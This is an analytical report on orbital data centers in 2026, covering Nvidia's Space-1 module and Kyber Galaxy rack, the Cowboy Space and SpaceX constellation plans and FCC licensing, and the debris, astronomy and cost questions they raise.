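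The full constellation, called Stampede, would have up to 20,000 satellites between 700 and 1,000 km up, each needing its own launch. Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies* gives an operating life of about five years, so Cowboy would have to launch 4,000 rockets a year, or 11 a day, to keep all 20,000 in service. No rocket company has come close to that rate. At those altitudes, the satellites would also pass through Earth's shadow for part of the year.

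In slides for the FCC, Cowboy Space contrasted the years needed to open a data center on the ground with the weeks needed for one in orbit. It counted the weeks from when a finished rocket is ready for its GPUs. Cowboy doesn't have a rocket yet. In October it tested part of an engine's combustion chamber, and *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) gives late 2028 for the first launch. The FCC hasn't approved the constellation, and in August it asked Cowboy for missing details, including the satellites' dimensions.

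### Who will fly the first Space-1 module

Aetherflux probably mentioned the module by name in Nvidia's March announcement because it was the only partner whose next computing satellite suited the module. The company had no earlier GPU satellite to build on, wanted data-center chips from the start and planned its first node for 2027, when Nvidia's Chen Su expected the module to be available. Starcloud wanted to launch its next satellite in October 2026, too early for the module, and had chosen Blackwell. The remaining partners had more immediate uses for smaller computers or for Nvidia's software.

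Cowboy repeated in May that it was working with Nvidia to deploy the modules. ISS Tracker's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* reported that a demonstration early in 2027 would use them. By October the company was describing Reason-2, a satellite due in 2027 that would run GPUs and process weather data for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Reason-2 is probably the same mission under a new name, though Cowboy hasn't confirmed that it will carry a Space-1 module. The FCC slides describe the computers on the later Stampede satellites as "hardware agnostic", so Cowboy could use something else.

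Only one report directly connects Starcloud to the module. Rising (2026), in *Data Centers in Space*, wrote that the company was "co-engineering" it with Nvidia but gave no source, and Nvidia's March release doesn't mention any such role. The report could be true, since the companies clearly work together and Starcloud has flight data that Nvidia would find useful. It could also be a loose description of Nvidia's investment in Starcloud and Starcloud's use of Nvidia chips.

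Neither company has announced that it has received a module. Cowboy's early-2027 demonstration is the only mission publicly linked to one. If Nvidia doesn't deliver the first modules until late 2027, Cowboy will have to postpone the flight or launch it with a different GPU.

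## Kyber Galaxy, the larger system announced with SpaceX in December 2026

SpaceX chose a far bigger computer than the Space-1 module for its own satellites. On 4 August 2026, it said it was working with Nvidia on the computing hardware for Starmind AI1, its first data-center satellite, according to Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit*. Each satellite would carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs. On 24 August, Nvidia (2026) said that SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, would base the first Starmind satellites on an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72, the 72-GPU rack that SpaceXAI was also buying for its data centers on the ground. Musk then said the first launches would take place in the fourth quarter of 2027, with a large increase in 2028, Tom's Hardware reported.

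On 1 December, at a GTC conference in Washington, Nvidia announced this adapted rack as Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia said it was designing the system with SpaceX and that the two companies would turn it into a reference architecture, a standard design other space companies could build on. SpaceX is the only customer named so far.

SpaceX may have started the design itself. Three weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cited SemiAnalysis on a custom NVL72 for use both on the ground and in orbit. Kessel has the same number of GPUs, CPUs and switch units as Kyber Galaxy, and both designs do away with the cables that normally link the GPUs. They are probably the same machine or close relatives. (Both names also come from *Star Wars*, for what that is worth.)

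The 2027 date is a target. Nvidia's release has the same "when-and-if-available" notice as its March release. SpaceX has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

### Inside the computer

Kyber Galaxy has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs as the ground rack, packed more tightly. GeekRadar describes 18 compute blades and nine switch blades, which are boards that slide into the enclosure, so each compute blade holds four GPUs and two CPUs. The switch blades pass data between the GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, so all 72 can work on one large model.

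In the ground rack, a spine of copper cables connects the compute and switch units. Kyber Galaxy's blades instead plug into a midplane, a circuit board with the wiring printed inside it. The board reported for Kessel has 84 layers because each of the 18 compute blades must connect to each of the nine switch blades, which makes 162 pairs, and every connection has many separate wires. A midplane takes up less room than cables, which could also shake loose during launch, but its connectors still have to withstand the shaking.

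Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for large-scale computing, told reporters that the space version was about one third the size and weight of the ground rack. The space version weighs about 0.5 tonnes, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia's technical post, however, describes one third of the mass and volume as a target.

The materials also have to change because many plastics and glues slowly release vapor in a vacuum, a process called outgassing. The vapor can settle on solar cells, lenses or radiators. A film on a radiator's white coating may darken in sunlight, so the radiator absorbs more heat and cools the chips less. Nvidia says it uses low-outgassing materials to limit this.

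Kyber Galaxy can also recover from single-event upsets, the bit flips caused by energetic particles, and it will need to do so often. If Rubin GPUs made errors as often as Google's Trillium chip would at 650 km, 72 of them would together produce an undetected wrong result about every 14 hours and an uncorrectable memory error about every 36 hours. Rubin's error rate will probably be higher, partly because most Starmind satellites would fly above 650 km, where there is more radiation. The system can recover from an error only after the error is detected. When 72 GPUs share one job, a crash in one can stop the rest, so restart time matters. Nvidia has published neither an error rate nor a restart time.

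### The figure of 3.6 exaflops

Nvidia's technical post promises "up to 3.6 exaflops" of inference per satellite with 4-bit numbers. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, and the ground version of a Rubin GPU has a listed peak of 50 petaflops, so

$$72 \times 50\ \text{petaflops} = 3{,}600\ \text{petaflops} = 3.6\ \text{exaflops}.$$

This figure is the full peak of the ground chips. It doesn't account for GPUs slowing down when the radiators can't keep up, or for time lost to radiation errors. It is also calculated with sparsity (skipping some multiplications), without which the peak would be 2.5 exaflops.

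Even so, one Starmind satellite would have far more computing power than anything now in orbit. With 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, its peak speed would be about 640 times that of the H100 on Starcloud-1, and about 230 times that of all ten Kepler satellites combined if those carry the fastest Jetson Orin.

Nvidia proposes using this much computing to answer requests from the ground and to analyze data from other satellites. TechSpot finds the second use more concrete, since it saves time and downlink capacity. But satellite pictures alone would use little of Kyber Galaxy's capacity. Searching one 8 km scene for airplanes takes about 10 trillion operations, as in the Pelican example. At a tenth of its 8-bit peak, Kyber Galaxy could search about 12,000 such scenes per second, while one Pelican photographs at most one per second. No imaging fleet produces that much, and no laser link now in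 service could deliver it. Heavier jobs, such as forming radar images or running large models on every picture, would use more of the capacity, but a fleet of these satellites would still have to earn most of its money from work sent up from Earth.

### What the satellite has to carry

The target of one third covers only the computer. According to Nvidia's product page, partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. TechSpot wasn't sure whether Buck's half tonne included the radiators, but that is very unlikely because partners provide the cooling. The design moves heat through liquid loops to radiators that unfold in orbit. This outlines a solution to the cooling problem that Huang left open in March, and SpaceX is responsible for most of the remaining work.

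Nvidia hasn't published Kyber Galaxy's power consumption. Supermicro plans for 227 kW per ground rack, and a rack would need about 190 kW at the lower of the two standard power settings. The areas in the table are these figures multiplied by the area needed per kilowatt under Turyshev's assumptions: 2.5 m² of radiator at 77 °C or 4.3 m² at 45 °C, and 5.6 m² of solar panels.

| Power of the computer | Radiator at 77 °C | Radiator at 45 °C | Solar array |
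|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 227 kW | 570 m² | 980 m² | 1,270 m² |
| 190 kW | 480 m² | 820 m² | 1,060 m² |

At full power, the solar array would be nearly five tennis courts in area and the radiator between two and four, at 261 m² per court. The radiator figures count emitting surface, so two-sided panels could be half as large. With the better solar cells that Gaalema and colleagues assume, the full-power array would shrink to about 790 m².

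These areas fit the little that is known about the satellite. The summary of *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives its size as 70 to 75 m. An array 70 m long and 18 m wide would have the area in the top row.

At Turyshev's 5 kg per square meter, the full-power radiators would weigh between 2.8 and 4.9 tonnes, far more than the half-tonne Kyber Galaxy they cool. His range of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt for a complete system puts the whole satellite at roughly 8 to 13 tonnes. SpaceX may do much better, since Starcloud is aiming for 15 kg per kilowatt, which would bring the satellite down to 3.4 tonnes. Shrinking the rack saves about one tonne in either case, but further savings will have to come mostly from the panels.

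Buck's figure of half a tonne, divided by 190 to 227 kW, gives 2.2 to 2.6 kg per kilowatt. Starcloud's 2024 white paper allowed 2.5 kg per kilowatt for the entire station, including solar panels. The computer alone would use about all of that allowance, even though Nvidia has specially lightened it for space.

### What became of the Space-1 module

Nvidia's product page of December 2026 lists Kyber Galaxy for orbital data centers and the Jetson and IGX computers for onboard processing, but doesn't mention the Space-1 module. No public statement says whether Nvidia has canceled the module, renamed it or merely stopped promoting it.

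The most likely successor to the Space-1 module is a smaller version of Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia says the system will come in two classes, NVL72 and NVL4. The 72 in NVL72 is the number of linked GPUs, so NVL4 should have four, as many as a single compute blade of the large system. It would peak at 200 petaflops with sparsity. It would draw 8 to 10 kW if its boards use as much power as the ground versions, and would need roughly 35 to 40 m² of radiator at 45 °C. That is a plausible size for the kind of customer the Space-1 module was meant for, companies that want data-center chips but can't build a satellite 70 m across.

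The two products don't match exactly. Nvidia's March release describes one Rubin GPU on the module, but the data-center board that SiliconANGLE took as the module's basis has two. An NVL4 computer could combine two such boards, in which case the module may remain as a component. The Space-1 name was in use until at least August, when StorageReview used it in a report on Starmind.

Cowboy Space, formerly Aetherflux, changed from Space-1 modules in May to racks of Vera Rubin GPUs in October, which may mean that it had already heard about the larger design. Nvidia's Chen Su gave Network World a 2027 date for the module, the same year as the target for Kyber Galaxy. The shared date is equally consistent with Kyber Galaxy replacing the module on the same schedule and with the two being separate products.

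### SpaceX's application for a million satellites

SpaceX had applied for a license before any of these announcements. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes the request of 30 January for up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. They would send data by laser to one another and to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which would pass it to the ground. The FCC regulates radio but not lasers, and it had jurisdiction because SpaceX also wanted a backup radio link for controlling the satellites. SpaceX accepted that this link must not interfere with other users and would not be protected from their interference.

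On 16 March 2026, the day of Huang's keynote in San Jose, SpaceX replied to its critics in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The reply includes an example of how SpaceX might arrange the satellites in shells, each a set of orbits at one height.

| Height, km | Tilt to the equator | Shells | Satellites |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 686–718 | 29–31° | 25 | 249,750 |
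| 707–744 | 97–98° | 22 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 | 29–31° | 25 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 | 99° | 22 | 253,858 |

The satellites tilted at 97 to 99 degrees would follow sun-synchronous orbits, presumably along the line between day and night, and would have sunlight nearly all the time, but the other half would not. In an orbit tilted by 30 degrees at about 700 km, a satellite can spend 35 minutes of each 99-minute lap in Earth's shadow. Running a 227 kW computer and its supporting equipment through that period would take about 165 kilowatt-hours of battery, as much as two electric cars, and a solar array at least 50% larger than one in constant sunlight. Switching off the GPUs in the dark instead would leave very expensive chips idle for up to a third of the time. Half of the constellation would therefore lose much of the advantage that is supposed to justify putting data centers in orbit.

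The full constellation of a million computers, at 227 kW each, would draw 227 gigawatts. Running all year, it would use about 2,000 terawatt-hours, twice what the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. A constellation this large seems intended more to reserve room for future growth than to serve as a construction plan.

### The license and its deadlines

The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026, six days before Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists the deadlines:

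| Deadline | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
|---|---:|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 10% |
| 25 November 2038 | 50% |
| 25 November 2040 | 100% |

SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines altogether. The FCC didn't, but the schedule is generous. SpaceX has twelve years to launch half of its constellation, while the FCC originally gave Amazon six years to launch half of its internet constellation. SpaceX should easily meet the first deadline if a Starmind satellite flies at any time in the next seven years. The last deadline is much harder. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would then have to launch 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day, to meet the last one.

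The license permits six combinations of orbital height and tilt. Szondy gives the range of heights as 500 to 1,002 km, so the FCC didn't approve the upper two thirds of the range SpaceX had applied for. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the FCC also restricted radio frequency use and required safeguards against interference.

Eight other companies have announced orbital data centers, according to a list that Smith cites from the Secure World Foundation, which works on keeping space usable. Four are American and will also need the FCC's approval, which none of them had when SpaceX received its own.

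### Collisions and debris

Amazon, its sister company Blue Origin and the satellite operator Viasat all raised the danger of crowding in orbit. All three compete with SpaceX or hope to, which SpaceX emphasized in its reply. NASA, which does not compete with SpaceX, asked about the same issues: collisions, debris, the disposal of old satellites and safe times for launches. SpaceX promised to share its deployment schedules with NASA and coordinate operations with the agency.

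SpaceX's main argument about crowding is that the satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude. It calculated this figure by drawing a tube 1 km wide around each planned orbital plane and adding up the volumes. The sum is right, since the tubes around the example's 1,544 planes fill about 55 million of 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers.

But volume is a poor measure of the danger, because satellites move and their paths cross. Each sun-synchronous ring in the example would hold more than 11,000 satellites about 4 km apart, so one would pass any point on the ring every half second. The two lower groups overlap between altitudes of 707 and 718 km, where satellites in crossing orbits would pass one another at 8 km per second or more. The risk comes mainly from failed satellites, since working ones can be steered to avoid each other.

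SpaceX has a record on satellite failures that no competitor can match. It reports more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation (one satellite working for one year is one satellite-year) and only one inactive satellite still in orbit. A constellation of a million satellites would reach 20,000 satellite-years in about a week. At a rate of one failed satellite left in orbit per 20,000 satellite-years, it would leave about 50 a year, which operators could probably track and avoid.

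But that rate is probably too low for Starmind. Starlink satellites fly at around 550 km or lower, where the thin air drags a dead one down within a few years, so the count of one leaves out dead satellites that have already fallen. At 800 km, debris often stays up for centuries, and at 1,000 km for longer. Starmind's huge panels are large targets. They would also catch more air, which would bring an intact satellite down sooner, but this would not help with the small, dense fragments left by a collision.

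Amazon had warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX answered that it had launched over 10,000 Starlinks and more than 1,000 satellites for customers without serious limits on launch times. It also plans to group the satellites into bands no more than 50 km thick, with few orbital planes in each shell, to leave gaps for rockets. This is reasonable evidence that launches could continue around a constellation of tens of thousands of satellites, but much weaker evidence for one 100 times the size of today's Starlink fleet.

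### Astronomy and the atmosphere

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. It expects the satellites to undermine decades of public spending on telescopes and to spoil the night sky for everyone else. If the satellites were spread evenly around Earth, about 6% of them, or 60,000, would be above the horizon at any moment, more than the 42,000 Starlinks that SpaceX plans in total.

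SpaceX aims to keep the satellites at magnitude 7 or fainter, as astronomers had asked. Higher magnitudes are fainter, and the naked eye can see stars down to about magnitude 6 in a very dark sky, so a satellite at magnitude 7 would be just too faint to see without binoculars. A large telescope would still record a bright streak, but the limit is meant mainly to keep the streak from spoiling the rest of the image. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, named after the same astronomer as Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, is among the telescopes most at risk because it surveys the whole southern sky.

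Dark coatings and careful steering can reduce the sunlight a satellite reflects, but not the infrared light from its radiators, because that is how it gets rid of heat. Each satellite would emit around 280 kW of infrared light. SpaceX offered to work with NASA and other agencies on ways to predict and avoid its laser beams, and to limit its radio use near radio telescopes. Telescopes that observe at the wavelengths of a warm radiator may only be able to avoid the light by not pointing at the satellites, which would get difficult with tens of thousands in the sky.

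Critics also worried about the satellites' effect on the atmosphere. A satellite that burns up on reentry leaves metal particles in the upper atmosphere, and scientists don't yet know how much damage large amounts would do to the ozone layer. If Starmind satellites last five years, as Starcloud and Cowboy expect theirs to, 200,000 would burn up every year, or about 550 a day. At 8 tonnes each, they would total 1.6 million tonnes a year. Replacing them would take 16,000 Starship flights a year, each carrying 100 tonnes.

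SpaceX promised to build up the constellation in phases, measure the effects and adjust its plans. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain risk if there is time to learn between phases, but the license's schedule makes that harder. After the first 100,000 satellites, due in 2035, SpaceX would have three years to launch another 400,000, most of them before the first large group had started to burn up.

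No American agency seems to be responsible for weighing these effects as a whole. The FCC ruled that harm to the environment or to astronomy was outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX had argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, doesn't apply to satellites in space, and that other agencies already review launches under that law. But launch reviews aren't designed to assess how bright a million satellites will look. The American Astronomical Society said in its statement that it wants the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

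## How investors and engineers judged the plan, and what the costs show

Nvidia's shares rose 1.65% to $183.22 on 16 March 2026, the day of Huang's keynote. J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026) credited the keynote and Nvidia's new chips, and put trading volume nearly 18% above its three-month average. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $72 billion to its market value, more than 30 times Starcloud's valuation five months later. The module had no price or release date, so it can explain very little of the rise.

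Huang gave investors a much bigger reason to buy in the same speech when he said he expected $1 trillion of business from Blackwell and Rubin chips by the end of 2027. His forecast a year earlier was $500 billion, but it ran only through 2026, and Fortune (2026) warned against reading the new figure as a doubling of demand. The whole market also rose that day, mostly because of optimism about oil, according to DePorre's *Nvidia's $1 Trillion Projection Is Surprisingly Bad News for Investors* (2026).

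Nvidia did not report space sales separately in the results it published in February 2026. Data centers brought in just over 91% of sales, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and any sales to satellite companies were included in the totals for other markets. Those sales were probably very small. If Kepler's 40 Jetsons were AGX Orins at the price of a developer kit, they cost about $80,000. Nvidia expected to take in about that much every eight seconds of the following quarter, for which it forecast revenue of $78 billion.

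Investors reacted more clearly to Planet, the only one of the six partners with publicly traded shares. Its shares rose 7.5% on 17 March, the day after it announced its work with Nvidia. StockStory's *Why Is Planet Labs (PL) Stock Soaring Today* (2026) cited both the deal and the approaching earnings report. The shares rose another 25.2% on 20 March, after Planet had reported record results, nearly $1 billion of orders and its first full year of adjusted profit. SatNews credited those figures and the company's AI plans. The first rise is fair evidence that investors liked the Nvidia deal, but it is weak evidence of what they thought of data centers in orbit, because most of the deal concerned processing images on the ground.

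Nvidia's shares had fallen about 30% in six months when it announced Kyber Galaxy in December. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, suspected that Nvidia timed the news to cheer up investors. A simpler explanation is that it held a conference that day and usually announces products at its conferences.

### Forecasts from two years to twenty

Most of the prominent people who have made predictions about orbital data centers would gain or lose money from them.

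| Who | When | Forecast or judgment | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | October 2025 | Gigawatt-scale centers in 10 to 20 years | Owns the rocket company Blue Origin and a large stake in Amazon, which rents out data centers on the ground |
| Philip Johnston, Starcloud | October 2025 | Nearly all new data centers in space within 10 years | Runs a company that builds them |
| Elon Musk | February 2026 | Space the cheapest place for AI computing in 2 to 3 years | Controls SpaceX, which sells launches and plans Starmind |
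| Bill Ray, Gartner | February 2026 | Spending on orbital data centers is a waste | None known; Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology |
| Jensen Huang | February 2026 | Economics poor, but improving | Nvidia sells chips for both places and has invested in Starcloud |

In his February 2026 statement on buying xAI, Musk calculated that if every tonne of satellite supplied 100 kW of computing, launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 gigawatts annually, "with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, by Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, quotes this but misdates it to October 2025. In December, Musk said that space would be "the most economically compelling place to put compute", according to Giella (2026), in *Nvidia launches major space computing plan as Huang testifies to Congress*. This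 time he gave no date and made the prediction conditional on reusing the whole Starship rocket. SpaceX was more cautious, warning investors that computing in orbit may never be commercially viable.

Three weeks before the GTC keynote, Huang was more candid about costs than he was on stage. When an analyst asked about computing in space during Nvidia's February earnings call, he answered, "The economics are poor today, but it is going to improve over time," Shaikh (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang Thinks Orbital Datacenters Have Poor Economics Right Now*. He saw the abundant energy and the room for large solar panels as advantages, and the lack of airflow as a problem. He also expected AI in space to have "very interesting applications", according to iTiger's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the latest tech CEO to cheer the potential*. Nvidia's March press release left out the poor economics. On 2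 December, Huang told an audience in Washington that companies could put factories and data centers in space, Kwon (2026) wrote in *젠슨 황 엔비디아 CEO, GTC 깜짝 등장…"우주에 데이터센터 둘 수도"*.

Like Musk, Bezos expects constant sunlight to eventually make computing cheaper in orbit than on the ground, but he thinks it will take a couple of decades. His caution deserves some weight because Blue Origin would also profit from the launches. However, Blue Origin is well behind SpaceX, so he would benefit if orbital computing developed more slowly.

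Venture investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Starcloud and Cowboy Space, but they may not expect the companies to succeed. Starcloud's $2.3 billion valuation would make sense to someone who gave it a 5% chance of becoming worth $46 billion. Even if Ray is right that most of the money will be lost, the investors may have made a reasonable bet.

Engineers have objections that better rockets wouldn't remove. Van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites of similar power. A very large model must be split across many racks during training, and the racks must constantly exchange results. On the ground, layers of switches can give every rack in one half of the building its own path to the other half, which takes at least 4,000 links. A satellite can aim lasers only at a few neighbors. Van Berkel calculates that a flat formation of 89 by 90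 satellites has about 89 links between its halves, and a cube with 20 satellites on each side has 400. If every link were equally fast, the ground network could carry at least 10 to 45 times as much data between its halves. Communication already took 20% to 50% of the time in his example of training a 175-billion-weight model on the ground.

He concludes that training the largest models in orbit is unlikely to compete, while inference may be feasible. Nvidia's plan is mainly for inference, so cost is the more important objection to it.

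### The price per kilogram that orbit can afford

Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers* contains the most useful public cost model. It leaves out the price of the chips, since a company has to buy them wherever it puts them, and asks whether everything around the chips costs less in orbit:

$$(L + B)\,m + C_{\text{link}} + C_{\text{ops}} \le C_{\text{ground}}$$

Here $L$ is the launch price per kilogram, $B$ is the cost of building and testing each kilogram of satellite, and $m$ is the satellite's mass in kilograms per kilowatt of computing. The next two terms are the costs per kilowatt of communicating with the ground and operating the satellites. $C_{\text{ground}}$ is the cost per kilowatt of the building, electrical equipment and cooling system that a data center on Earth needs. Turyshev puts it at $10,000 to $40,000.

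The mass matters so much because it multiplies the first two costs. In Turyshev's main example, solar panels account for 16.9 kg per kilowatt and radiators for 12.5 kg. Structure, propulsion, shielding, communications and the packaging of the computers add 5 to 30 kg, for a total of 34 to 59 kg.

For a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt, computing in orbit costs the same as on the ground only if building and launching the satellite together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, or about $3,360 per kilogram. The launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that combined break-even cost. Every extra $1,000 per kilowatt for communications and operations lowers the break-even cost by $25 per kilogram.

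Supporters could fairly argue that SpaceX builds satellites that weigh less per kilowatt than this. Van Berkel gives its third-generation Starlink a mass of 2 tonnes and 100 kW of solar power, or 20 kg per kilowatt. If other equipment needs a quarter as much power as the computers, as Turyshev assumes, the figure becomes 25 kg per kilowatt of computing. The affordable launch price would then rise to between $400 and $1,600 per kilogram, still well below the price of a Falcon 9 launch. But van Berkel estimated the 100 kW from the area of the panels, and a Starlink doesn't need radiators for a rack of GPUs running day and night.

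Other estimates look better because they count less hardware. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) repeats a calculation in which a tonne of solar panels supplies 500 kW, so launching the panels at $2,500 per kilogram costs $5,000 per kilowatt. The calculation leaves out the launch of the radiators and the rest of the satellite. The panels would also have to produce 500 watts per kilogram, three times the best figure in the range Turyshev uses. At the same launch price, launching a complete satellite of 40 kg per kilowatt would cost $100,000 per kilowatt.

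Turyshev's second condition is that the link to the ground must be able to carry the data the work requires. A laser with a peak rate of 200 gigabits per second averages only about 26, because clouds block it and the satellite is often out of sight of a station. For one megawatt of computers running at 80% load, that average allows 14.8 GB of data per kilowatt-hour.

Text needs much less than that. Gaalema and colleagues estimate about 0.2 joules per token, so a kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens, or 70 MB of text. A chatbot would use less than 1% of the link, so Tomaswick's argument in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (2026) that limited bandwidth will keep orbital data centers from answering users' requests anytime soon may hold for video but not for chatbots. Saving a terabyte of training progress every hour would take 2.2 gigabits per second, which is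 about a tenth over the limit of a planned 2-gigabit-per-second link, rather than more than seven times over, as Tomaswick reports. The satellites could also keep most of the copies in orbit.

### What one kilowatt costs to launch and to run on Earth

A smaller sum shows how far launch prices have to fall before sunlight in orbit is a bargain. Take a satellite of 40 kg per kilowatt that works for five years, launched at the current Falcon 9 price:

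$$\frac{40\ \text{kg/kW} \times \$3{,}360/\text{kg}}{5\ \text{years}} \approx \$26{,}900\ \text{per kW per year}.$$

Van Berkel puts the energy bill of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground at $0.6 billion a year, or $600 per kilowatt. Its cooling equipment costs $5 billion to $10 billion, which adds about $500 per kilowatt a year if the equipment lasts 15 years. Electricity and cooling together therefore cost about $1,100 per kilowatt a year, or one twenty-fourth of the launch cost.

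The next table repeats the calculation for other launch prices and for two lighter satellites. Starcloud hopes to reach 15 kg per kilowatt with Starcloud-3, and Musk's 100 kW per tonne equals 10 kg per kilowatt.

| Launch price per kg | 40 kg/kW | 15 kg/kW | 10 kg/kW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $3,360 (Falcon 9 in 2026) | $26,900 | $10,100 | $6,700 |
| $1,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $200 (hoped for from Starship) | $1,600 | $600 | $400 |
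| $100 | $800 | $300 | $200 |
| Break-even with $1,100 a year | $138/kg | $367/kg | $550/kg |

At today's price, even Musk's satellite costs six times as much to launch as electricity and cooling cost on Earth. At $200 per kilogram, launching the lighter satellites would cost less than electricity and cooling on Earth, but launching Turyshev's would still cost more. Much of the disagreement between optimists and skeptics is therefore about the satellite's mass. Van Berkel calls the launch cost of a gigawatt "modest" at $2 billion, but he uses Musk's mass and the hoped-for price. At 40 kg per kilowatt and the Falcon 9 price, it would be $134 billion, more than twice his highest estimate for a data center on the ground, including its computers.

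Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the best-documented account of how launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram. They find that SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If this continues, the price would drop below $200 by about 2035, once SpaceX had launched another 370,000 tonnes. That would take about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or twice as many at the 100 tonnes that others assume. They also calculate a cost of $38 per kilogram for a Starship whose parts all fly 100 times.

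SpaceX doesn't have to pass lower launch costs on to its customers. Its advertised price for a Falcon 9 launch went from $62 million in 2018 to $74 million in 2026, so it stayed roughly flat after inflation even as the rocket flew hundreds more times. If no competing rocket is available, SpaceX could launch its own data centers at cost and charge Starcloud several times as much. Orbital computing might then be profitable for SpaceX years before it is for anyone else.

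### How long the satellite has to last

The calculation so far makes the ground look cheaper by leaving out the cost of its buildings and electrical equipment, and makes orbit look cheaper by leaving out the cost of making the satellite. Turyshev's model includes both. However, its basic comparison covers only upfront costs, so it leaves out the electricity bill on the ground and doesn't account for a building usually outlasting a satellite.

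All of these can go into one annual comparison. Suppose the ground facility lasts 15 years and uses $600 of electricity per kilowatt each year, and the satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt. Ignoring interest, communications and repairs, orbit breaks even at these combined prices for launching and building the satellite:

| Satellite's working life | Ground facility $10,000/kW | Ground facility $20,000/kW | Ground facility $40,000/kW |
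|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 years | $158/kg | $242/kg | $408/kg |
| 10 years | $317/kg | $483/kg | $817/kg |
| 15 years | $475/kg | $725/kg | $1,225/kg |

With a satellite that lasts five years and a $20,000 ground facility, launching at $200 per kilogram would leave $42 per kilogram to build the satellite. A family car costs about $20 per kilogram and an airliner more than $1,000, so the satellite's cost per kilogram would have to be much closer to the car's. If SpaceX cut the satellite's mass to 10 kg per kilowatt, every figure in the table would be four times as high and the target would look much easier to reach.

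A later paper by Turyshev also includes the cost of the computers, according to Tomaswick. It finds that orbital data centers would cost 19% to 29% more than those on the ground, even with launches at $100 per kilogram. The two would cost the same only if electricity on the ground rose to around 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what industrial users pay in states like Texas. The gap is probably this small because the chips make up a large part of both totals.

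A company facing years without a grid connection might pay 29% extra, but orbit could help only a few such companies at first. Turyshev calculates that American data centers will add 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average demand each year between 2023 and 2028. Putting just that growth in orbit, at 40 kg per kilowatt, would require launching 136,000 to 368,000 tonnes a year, or four to ten Starship flights a day carrying 100 tonnes each.

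### Repairs and chips that age quickly

Orbital data centers would need maintenance unless their owners accepted losing every part that broke, though Musk claims they need none. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev works out what is needed to keep one megawatt of computing running. The design puts the computers in 200 removable 5 kW cartridges spread over ten satellites, with an eleventh in reserve, and uses robots to replace parts.

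He assumes that 12% of the cartridges fail each year, or 24 of the 200. Storage units, optical transceivers, pumps and other parts bring the total to about 70 unplanned replacements. Planned upgrades add 323 to 349 more, so the robots would replace more than one part a day. Supplies from Earth would come to 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes a year, with a central estimate of 6.6 tonnes. These figures are design assumptions, since nobody has run a data center in orbit long enough to know the failure rates.

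At $200 per kilogram, launching 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year for each megawatt costs $1,320 per kilowatt, excluding the price of the parts. Electricity and cooling on the ground cost $1,100. The robots, spare parts and removable panels needed for servicing also raise the station's mass to about 61 kg per kilowatt. Over a life of 10 to 15 years, the station and its supplies require launching an average of 11 to 13 kg per kilowatt each year. A disposable satellite with a mass of 40 kg per kilowatt and a five-year life requires only 8 kg. SpaceX's apparent plan to replace whole satellites may therefore be sensible, as long as the chips survive.

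If the GPUs fail at Turyshev's rate and nobody replaces them, 45% will have failed after five years, and the owner will have lost a quarter of the computing expected over that time. A rack of Blackwell GPUs costs about $25,000 per kilowatt, based on a price of $3 million for 120 kW. A quarter of that is about $6,200 per kilowatt over the five years, or $1,240 a year, which is twice the electricity bill on the ground.

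Delays before launch also cost money. If the rack loses its value over five years, it loses about $5,000 per kilowatt each year. Six months of testing and waiting for a rocket therefore costs $2,500 per kilowatt, as much as four years of electricity on the ground. A company on the ground also loses money when finished racks sit idle waiting for a grid connection, but it can often order the racks later. A satellite builder must have them early enough to test them as part of the spacecraft.

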